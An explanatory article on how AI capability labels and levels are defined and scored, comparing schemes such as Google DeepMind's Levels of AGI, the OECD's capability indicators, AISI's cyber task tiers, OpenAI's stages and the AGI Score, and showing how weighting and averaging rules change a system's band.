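# AI capability bands: what labels from "early research" to "reliably exceeds humans" mean, and how far they can be checked

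## What is a capability band, and what does it claim?

A capability band is a range on a scale of AI capability that carries a verbal label, such as "early research" or "reliably exceeds humans". Evaluators test an AI system, convert the results into a position on the scale, and report the label of the band it falls in. Educators used such bands long before AI laboratories did. For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) sorts American pupils' scores into "basic", "proficient" and "advanced". AI bands inherited much of their vocabulary and many of their problems from educational testing.

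### From test answers to a label

A capability band is based on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU-Pro, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a model that answers 89.3% of them correctly scores 0.893.

One benchmark tests only a narrow range of abilities, so evaluators often combine results from several into a single composite score. The definition in the *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) requires only that they be combined by a specified formula, and formulas vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The formula gives ten broad abilities equal weight, as AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* explains,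 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored roughly halfway up this scale. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a statistical model that estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of many AI models. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a value means nothing in isolation.

A cut score is the point on the scale where one band ends and the next begins. If "proficient" starts at 60, a pupil with 59 is "basic". A descriptor is a sentence or two describing what a test-taker in a given band can do, which newspapers usually leave out when they print the label. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* reproduces NAEP's descriptor for basic reading at age nine or ten, under which pupils should understand the overall meaning of a text and make simple inferences. Advanced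 pupils should also be able to judge a text critically.

Any label that mentions humans also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the same scale as AI models. The average human was at 0.55, a skilled generalist at 1.54, a domain expert at 2.54, a committee of domain experts at 2.97 and a top performer at 4.53. GPT-5, at 2.81, was above the domain expert and below the committee, so whether it "exceeded humans" depends on which group it is compared with.

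Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this. They take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, divide it by the error one would expect in that gap, and compute

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

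where $n$ is the number of test items. (They use its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison.) Take an invented benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model gets 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The expected error comes to about 7.5 points, the gap is only 2, and $S$ is 0.93, close to its maximum of 1. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index measures crowding among the leaders, so it can also be high when all of them do badly; the authors call that case stagnation. Either way, a composite built from such tests has trouble telling a strong system from a much stronger one.

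Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A written theory test may be good evidence that a learner knows the traffic rules but poor evidence that she can park. NCME therefore wants separate evidence for each interpretation of a score. Only 53.4% of the AI benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed came with a justification of why they are a valid measure of something important. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that results sometimes correlate more strongly between tests with a similar format than between tests meant to measure the same ability. Two tests may therefore agree because they use the same kind of scoring, rather than because both measure an ability such as "reasoning".

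### An invented ladder

Real schemes differ in the number of bands, their wording and which people count as "humans". The following ladder is invented solely to give the worked examples a common scale.

| Composite score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0–19 | early research |
| 20–39 | works in demonstrations |
| 40–59 | useful under supervision |
| 60–79 | comparable to skilled humans |
| 80–100 | reliably exceeds humans |

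The cut scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80, so a system with 79.9 still belongs to the band "comparable to skilled humans".

The bands are numbered in even steps, but their labels describe different kinds of things. "Early research" describes a stage of development. "Useful under supervision" is criterion-referenced, meaning that it depends on what the system can do, regardless of how many people can do the same. "Reliably exceeds humans" is at least partly norm-referenced, since it depends on how the system would rank within some group of people. If those people became better at the tasks, the system could lose the top label without changing, but their improvement would not affect whether it counts as "useful under supervision".

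### Three claims in one label

Suppose a system scores 84 on a test and its developer announces that it "reliably exceeds humans". That makes three claims: the system scored 84, a score of 84 beats a certain group of people, and the system will do as well on work outside the test. Most readers care about the third claim, but the developer's evidence may support little besides the first.

The claim that the system scored 84 is about a past event. To check it, an outsider needs to know the exact version of the system, the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts, and ideally reruns the test. This is the easiest of the claims to check, and it is narrow. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a benchmark score records only the responses to the benchmark, not the output of a product built on the same model or the finished work after a human has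 reviewed it.

To show that a score of 84 beats people, someone has to recruit people, give them the same tasks under comparable conditions, and report who they were. Rerunning the test on the machine doesn't show how people would score. Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out of their definition of saturation partly because human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

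Even with a good human baseline, whether a model "exceeds humans" on a composite score depends partly on how the tests are weighted, because people and models have different strengths. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and close to chance on difficult science questions like those in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single index cannot reproduce both orderings. Suppose a person scores 95 on puzzles and 30 on science, and a model scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, the model wins by 72.5 to 62.5. If puzzles count three times as much as science, the same scores put the person ahead by about 79 to 66.

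The claim about work outside the test needs evidence from that work. This evidence is called a criterion measure, an independent measure of the real competence that the score is supposed to predict. Reynolds uses an example from law to show why more test questions of the same kind are not enough. A model answers a set of legal questions correctly. Its success fits three descriptions equally well: "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied", and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". A thousand more questions from the same template might never reveal which description is right, but the descriptions predict different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a live search, current authorities and citations.

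In a similar real case, vendors of legal-research tools advertised that the tools' design made them free of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. A preregistered evaluation, which Reynolds cites, later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had argued from design rather than from a benchmark score, but they too had inferred performance at work without measuring it.

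Collecting one good study for each claim is also not enough. Reynolds's main argument is that two inferences can each have adequate support while the inference that combines them has none. For example, a developer may show that its model beats lawyers on exam questions, and a law firm may show that memos from a tool built on that model are good after the firm's lawyers have corrected them. Even if both studies are sound, neither shows that the exam score predicts the quality of the memos. The firm's study would justify using the tool at that firm whatever the model had scored, but it gives very little support to the label "reliably exceeds humans" because humans corrected the output.

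Some people define their labels carefully. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab states that "Domain Expert" on its scale means matching or exceeding the accuracy of human experts on specific, closed-ended benchmark tasks, and adds that models do not exceed experts on all axes. Under this definition, the label covers only a model's benchmark score and how it compares with human experts. But without the definition, the words "Domain Expert" suggest much broader ability.

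Ranking two systems takes less evidence than justifying the wording of their band labels. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two steps, one from a measurement to the thing measured and another from there to what one cares about. Someone who beats a classmate on a maths test is probably better at maths, even if both steps are imprecise. Similarly, there can be good grounds for placing one system in a higher band than another even when the wording of both labels is not well founded.

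### What banding gains and loses

A reader without training in the field can't do anything with a score of "73.4", but a label such as "comparable to skilled humans" at least addresses a question they might have. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body behind the PISA school tests, gives a real example of the problem with scores. OpenAI's o1 model earned 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, and OECD's *From PISA to AI* says that no one really knows whether this means AI is ready for use throughout the economy.

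On the invented ladder, systems that score 60 and 79 share a label despite the 19-point gap, while systems that score 79 and 80 get different labels. Most tests cannot distinguish well between scores that close, as Zieky and Perie note about pupils, so luck can decide the category near a cut score. The OECD faced a similar problem when its experts rated the language models of November 2024. The experts placed them at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 on the language scale, but the summary table lists only a 3.

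The saturation study shows that labels can be more fragile than the ranking beneath them. Akhtar and colleagues sorted their index into five bins, from "very low" to "very high", and then varied their assumptions. When they used the full number of test items instead of its square root, the order of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same bin. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, though larger jumps are possible. The invented 400-question benchmark would drop from "very high" (0.93) to "low" (0.24) on the same test results.

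With fewer bands, a system is less likely to land in the wrong one by chance, but each band hides larger differences between systems. Zieky and Perie advise using at most three or four categories, because more become difficult to tell apart. The invented ladder exceeds that limit by one.

A label based on a composite score also hides an uneven profile, in which a system is far above people on some tasks and far below them on others. If the components have equal weights, a system that scores 70 on all of them and a system that scores 95 on half and 45 on the rest both get a composite of 70. Both get the label "comparable to skilled humans", which would mislead an employer who needs the second system for tasks in its weak half. Printing the composite score next to the label shows how close a system is to a cut score, but only the component scores reveal an uneven profile.

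### The case for labels

People who build such schemes know most of this but still think labels are useful, mainly because they help people discuss AI. Without a shared vocabulary, a minister, a journalist and an engineer can all say "human-level" and mean different systems. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" as a "common language" for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They also wanted criteria that policymakers and regulators could use, and a way to discuss the path to AGI without arguing over a single endpoint. The OECD wants a measure that is "understandable and policy-relevant", and designed its scales for people outside the field.

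Morris and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation as a precedent. SAE International, a body of engineers that writes vehicle standards, published the levels in 2014 to provide common terminology, according to its leaflet *Automated Driving*. The 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, lists the expected benefits: clarifying what the human driver has to do, helping lawmakers settle which vehicles a rule covers, and saving time by giving everyone a shorthand.

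The precedent is good evidence that numbered levels can organise a public discussion, but much weaker evidence that capability can be measured, because the driving levels are not based on measurement. SAE International explains that manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed a feature to do, and that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify it. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even when it meets a road it cannot handle. The levels describe how the driver and the machine divide the work of driving. They are categories, so fractions such as 2.5 are incorrect, and they do not rank merit, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3.

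A capability band has none of these protections. It stands for a measured result, a higher band is supposed to be better, and repeated failures at work count against the label. Morris and colleagues concede part of this difficulty when they write that a system that reaches a level on a benchmark may not match it in use. Their example is the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rate "Expert" by the quality of its best pictures but perhaps only "Competent" in the hands of ordinary users, who struggled to write prompts that brought out that quality. They also call their placements of systems approximate. Unambiguous placements would require a standard benchmark of tasks, which they outlined but did not build.

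## What do the main schemes say at each level?

No standard benchmark settles which level a system belongs at, so a level's meaning depends on its wording, and the main schemes define their levels in different terms. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI compares a system with a percentile of skilled people. The OECD's indicators describe how a system behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. OpenAI's stages name the role an AI system could fill, and the levels of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. Because of these differences, Apple's assistant Siri has a higher level number than ChatGPT in Google DeepMind's scheme but a lower one on the OECD's language scale.

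### Percentiles of people: Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues classify a system by its performance compared with people and by its generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
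|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
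| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", but Morris and colleagues now prefer "Exceptional" because they think it describes the level better. "Virtuoso AGI" in an older text refers to the same level.

A system is compared with an unskilled person at level 1, with adults who have the relevant skill at levels 2 to 4, and with everyone at level 5. For English writing, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count as skilled, so a system at the 50th percentile writes better than half of those adults. That is harder than writing better than half of all adults.

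A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so their overall level was Emerging AGI.

Morris and colleagues do not fix how many tasks count as "most". They write that, for practical purposes, a system reaches a level if it passes the majority of a future AGI benchmark at that level. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%. They add that finding tasks people can typically do but the system cannot is enough to deny it a level. This fits a strict rule better than a lenient one.

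The definition of "most" can change a system's rating by two levels. A system might reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults on four tasks out of ten, the 95th on two, the 60th on two and the 40th on the last two. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert, because it reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks. If it means at least 80%, the system is Competent. If it means at least 90%, a rule that Morris and colleagues mention as a possibility but do not adopt, the system is only Emerging.

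Narrow systems avoid this problem because they do so few tasks. Morris and colleagues call AlphaFold Superhuman because it predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists. That rating could be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how much weight protein folding gets relative to essay writing.

The scheme helps clarify arguments about AGI. Morris and colleagues place several existing definitions on their scale, and these fall at very different levels. Some researchers argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, which corresponds to level 1. Many older definitions fit level 2. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to level 4.

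The ladder is less useful for tracking progress because it has no benchmark to rerun when a new model comes out. In 2026 Google DeepMind proposed cognitive profiles, which compare a system with people ability by ability.

### Descriptions of behaviour: the OECD's indicators

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators mainly describe what a system at each level does, which a percentile doesn't show. They consist of nine scales with five levels each. Two of the scales, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence, concern robots, and a third concerns vision. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory.

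OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Ideally, formal tests with comparable results for machines and people would support every level. Many abilities have no such tests, so the experts used the available evidence and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

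The language scale, slightly condensed from the OECD's full version, runs as follows. ("Modalities" are forms of input and output, such as text, speech and images, and a "corpus" is a collection of texts.)

| Level | What a system can do | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour; combines up-to-the-minute world knowledge with critical thinking in real settings; picks up any language from little data; learns continuously | video captioning, structured reasoning |
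| 4 | Interprets context appropriately; uses web-scale knowledge to analyse complex subjects; handles all modalities and a very diverse set of languages, including some with few resources; improves between major versions without a significant redesign | dialogue |
| 3 | Reliably understands and produces correct meanings; draws on several corpora; shows some problem solving, logic and social reasoning; handles most modalities and a variety of languages; improves through fine-tuning | essay scoring, text classification |
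| 2 | Produces grammatical language; draws on a single corpus; does basic problem solving; handles two modalities in the best-resourced languages; needs retraining to improve | parsing sentences |
| 1 | Matches keywords; has no world knowledge or reasoning; handles text in one language; follows rules written by people | keyword web search |

Each row covers language quality, modalities, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. A real system rarely fits one row on all six. For such cases, OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to show most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably".

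Under this rule, the language models of November 2024 got a 3, although the experts saw them as a borderline case. The models could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning, tended to hallucinate, and could not keep learning as they went along, but they met most of the other requirements for level 3, which was enough for the rating.

The OECD's methodology chapter sets a stricter rule, under which a rating means that AI can simulate *all* aspects of the capability up to that level, although any specific system may lack some of them. This makes sense for the field as a whole, because its best systems can make up for one another's gaps. Under this rule, a single language model in 2024 would have received a rating of 2.

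The full ratings for November 2024 were:

| Rating | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; robotic intelligence |

These ratings combine the best systems of several kinds, so they don't describe a single system such as ChatGPT. The example for level 3 in creativity is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies by playing against itself, whereas typical language models were at level 2. The level 2 rating in problem solving is based on specialised planning software. Language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1.

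Two systems with the same rating may have little in common. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both at level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

A 3 on one scale also does not represent the same progress as a 3 on another. Hallucinations disappear at level 5 of the knowledge scale, and the language scale puts critical thinking at level 5 too. But the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help reduce hallucinations, at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that different groups of experts disagreed about how hard hallucination would be to fix, and that it may have to harmonise the scales.

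All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes partly to how it built the scales. The experts used level 1 for things AI had done for years, and levels 4 and 5 generally for things it still could not do reliably, so the systems of the day were almost certain to be rated in the middle. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI in 2024 was halfway to human ability. A later move from 3 to 4 on an unchanged scale would be much more informative, because the experts would not have written the descriptors around the systems they were rating.

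That comparison does not seem to be available yet. The OECD said in 2025 that it would update the scales in early 2026, but no new ratings appear to have been published. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper from February 2026, still used the ratings from late 2024.

Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so the old ratings' criticism of AI's analytical reasoning looks dated. Using information up to October 2025, they still listed hallucination and continual learning as weaknesses. *The OECD AI exposure measure* also uses the nine scales, comparing AI's abilities with what each occupation requires to estimate how exposed the occupation is to AI. A rating that is a level too low would make some jobs look less exposed than they are.

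### Difficulty of tasks: the AI Security Institute's tiers

AISI attaches its labels to tasks instead of systems. Each of its "narrow" cyber tasks tests a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability in software or breaking a piece of cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, gives a breakdown of 70 of them.

| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
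|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | a technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model gets a separate success rate in each tier, so uneven performance remains visible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the best models at 50% on apprentice tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also reported that in 2025 a model had completed expert-level tasks for the first time. A person with ten years' experience would probably complete nearly all the apprentice tasks. A model that fails half of them but solves an expert task doesn't match a person at any career stage, and "expert-level" describes only the task it solved.

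The tiers are easy to picture, but the years of experience that define them vary between documents. "Apprentice" meant less than one year of experience in the December report and one to three years by mid-2026. AISI's expert tasks typically require more than ten years, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described the same milestone as a task requiring "up to 10 years". A reader who compares results across these documents may mistake a change in the definition for a change in the models. The expert tier also has only eight tasks, so solving one more raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

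AISI also measures difficulty by time. It estimates how long a task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded on nearly 100% of the longest narrow tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), so this set of tasks is close to being too easy to measure further progress.

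For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. Compromising it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much better defended cyber range whose designers had not planted a route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

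The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

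Even so, this progress is hard to express in the four tiers because they end at "expert". A model that solved all eight expert tasks would have the same results on the narrow tasks whether it failed on Zero Energy or succeeded every time.

### Roles and effects: OpenAI and Greenblatt

OpenAI's stages came to light in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown them to its staff. There are five:

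1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage at the time and thought it was close to the second.

The names are easy to remember and more informative to a manager than a percentile. But there is no rule for deciding when a system has reached a stage. On Zero Energy, for instance, the Astra models received a single objective and worked towards it for many hours, which makes them agents in any ordinary sense. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and devised new techniques. Whether that makes them innovators depends on how new an invention has to be and how often the system has to produce one.

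OpenAI's stages also combine how capable a system is with how much people let it do alone. Morris and colleagues separate the two by defining six levels of autonomy in addition to their levels of performance. The autonomy levels run from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people may still choose less, for safety or because they want to do the work themselves. A hospital, for example, could use a very capable system only to answer doctors' questions. Morris and colleagues' scheme would rate that system high on performance and low on autonomy. In OpenAI's scheme, it is unclear whether the system's stage depends on what it could do or on what the hospital allows.

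Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a scale based on AI's effects in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). AI accelerates research labour threefold, for example, if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. The lower two of his four main levels are AI that gives a threefold acceleration and AI that gives a tenfold one. The upper two are defined by comparison with people, as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and AI that is very superhuman.

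A tenfold acceleration of labour does not make AI progress ten times as fast, as Greenblatt points out, because research also needs computing power. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let progress $R$ depend on labour $L$ and computing power $C$ as

$$R = L^{a}\,C^{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the relative importance of labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, $a$ is 0.5, and ten times as much labour with the same computers raises $R$ by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If $a$ is 0.8, the factor is about 6.3. (Both values of $a$ are invented.) A reader who takes "10x" for the speed of progress could be wrong by a factor of three.

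An effect on research is much closer than a test score to what most people worry about or hope for, which is why some thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks refer to effects. The scale also has no list of test tasks, so it cannot saturate as a benchmark does.

However, someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without the AI, and people are not good at this even for their own work. Hobbs and colleagues describe one trial of coding assistants in which developers completed tasks at a 26% higher rate, and another in which experienced developers became about 20% slower while believing that the tools had sped them up. Those trials tested older tools, but it is still hard to judge one's own speed-up. The speed-up also depends on the company, because the same model may speed up a firm whose researchers spend their days writing code more than one whose researchers mostly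 wait for experiments to finish.

### Where the scales begin and end

Morris and colleagues and the OECD both placed some of the same systems, so their numbers can be compared directly.

| System | Levels of AGI | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | 2 (Competent, narrow) | 2 in language |
| ChatGPT | 1 (Emerging, general), in 2023 | 3 in language, 2 in social interaction, in 2024 |
| AlphaZero | 5 (Superhuman, narrow) | 3 in creativity |

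ChatGPT's improvement between the two ratings explains only part of the difference. Morris and colleagues rated Siri on a narrow set of tasks and ChatGPT on nearly everything a person can do with their mind. The OECD rated both on language, where ChatGPT was clearly better. AlphaZero beats every human at its games, which is all that "Superhuman Narrow AI" requires, but the higher levels of the OECD's creativity scale require qualities such as intentionality and self-assessment. For all three systems, a level number can be misleading without its scheme and column.

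The lower ends differ just as much. On the invented ladder, "early research" means that work on a problem has barely begun and the AI hardly works. The OECD's level 1 means that AI solved the problem long ago, as with keyword search. The OECD notes that AI at the bottom levels is often superhuman, because it does the same things as people but faster and more accurately. Logistics planning software, for example, outperforms people and is at level 2. A low OECD level can therefore describe a dependable product that is better than any human at what it does.

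At the top, the OECD's level 5 means human equivalence, as does 100% on the AGI Score, while level 5 in Levels of AGI means outperforming all humans. A headline saying "AI reaches level 5" would therefore be ambiguous unless it named the scheme. Hobbs and colleagues define one version of AGI as a 5 on all nine OECD scales, and describe a superintelligence as ">5" on seven of them, which is above the top of the scale.

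The OECD criticises "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure. It somewhat overstates what Morris and colleagues require, since it adds "across all tasks" where they ask for most. But the objection about measurement is sound. Suppose a system beats each of 300 people chosen at random from the world's population. The largest share $p$ of humanity that could still beat it, at 95% confidence, follows from

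$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 1%, or some 80 million people. In practice, evaluators have to compare the system with recognised champions. That works for chess, but for many kinds of work, such as managing a team or comforting a patient, nobody knows who the champions are.

The OECD's top level has a similar weakness, because some of its descriptors describe abilities that no person has. A system at level 5 in language can learn any language on the fly from small datasets. At level 5 in social interaction it has an unlimited social memory, and in problem solving it handles complex problems across science, law, education and medicine. An AI system could therefore outperform every living person on most of what the scales cover and still fall short of the OECD's "human equivalence".

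## How do test results become a position on a scale?

The OECD's experts placed AI systems on their scales partly by judgement. Other evaluators compute a position from test results, but they still need judgement to choose the formula. They can average the results, infer a hidden ability from them, or compare what a system can do with what each question demands. Depending on the formula, the same test results can place a system several bands higher or lower.

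### Averaging: the AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, calculates an AGI Score by adding up points for ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century of analysing test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
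|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

"Storage" is the ability to keep learning from new experience, and "retrieval" is the ability to recall stored knowledge quickly and correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points for each ability among narrower skills. For retrieval, a model can earn up to 6 points for fluency and up to 4 for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations. Some of the small weights look odd, such as the one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is as much as planning is worth.

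For the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they set no fixed questions and leave graders free to use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the test, but it also means two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the ten abilities equally, to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Someone who thinks that a system that cannot learn from experience is missing something fundamental might give memory storage 30% of the total and split the rest equally among the other nine abilities. GPT-5's score would then drop from 57% to 44%. Leaving memory storage out altogether would instead raise the score to 63%. On the invented ladder, GPT-5 would be "useful under supervision" at 44% and "comparable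 to skilled humans" at 63%.

### What an average does to an uneven profile

An average lets high scores make up for low ones. A system that scores 95 on eight components and 20 on the other two averages 80, just enough for the label "reliably exceeds humans". If evaluators instead judge the system by its weakest component, it scores 20 and gets the label "works in demonstrations".

There are many rules between these extremes. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages called generalised means:

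$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the component scores, and $p$ controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. The ordinary (arithmetic) average has $p = 1$. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. Four common rules give the invented system four different labels.

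| Rule | Score | Label on the invented ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 80 | reliably exceeds humans |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 70 | comparable to skilled humans |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 54 | useful under supervision |
| Weakest component | 20 | works in demonstrations |

GPT-5's overall score depends even more on the averaging rule because its profile contains a zero. Fourati reports 58% for the arithmetic mean (one point above the total in the table of abilities), 16% for the geometric mean and 0% for the harmonic mean. Fourati's own measure averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

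The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39%, even though nobody can tell a memory score of one millionth from a score of 1% in practice. For a similar reason, a small improvement can have a large effect. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

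Fourati argues that an average of 24% describes GPT-5 better than one of 58%, partly because versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the scores depend on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles, and a harder or easier set would have matched a different average.

Whether strengths make up for weaknesses depends on the task. You can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so good hearing helps when the light is bad. But if a job requires remembering what a client said last month, skill at calculus doesn't help. Hendrycks and colleagues describe some partial substitutes in AI systems. Developers give a model a very long input because it can't store new memories, or connect it to a search engine because it can't reliably recall facts. These substitutes work up to a point, but Hendrycks and colleagues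 consider them brittle and expect long inputs to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, which fits poorly with a score that simply adds the parts up. The paper acknowledges this, warning that a system with an AGI Score of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

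Systems after GPT-5 also had uneven profiles. Hobbs and colleagues described systems in 2026 that did gold-medal mathematics but also hallucinated, and an average score would not describe either the mathematical ability or the hallucinations well.

### Inferring a hidden ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing averages also requires scores from every system on the same tests, and these rarely exist. Developers stop running old tests when they become too easy, and nobody runs every new test on old models. Even when two models have each been run on ten tests, their averages may not be comparable, because 90% on an easy test shows less ability than 90% on a hard one.

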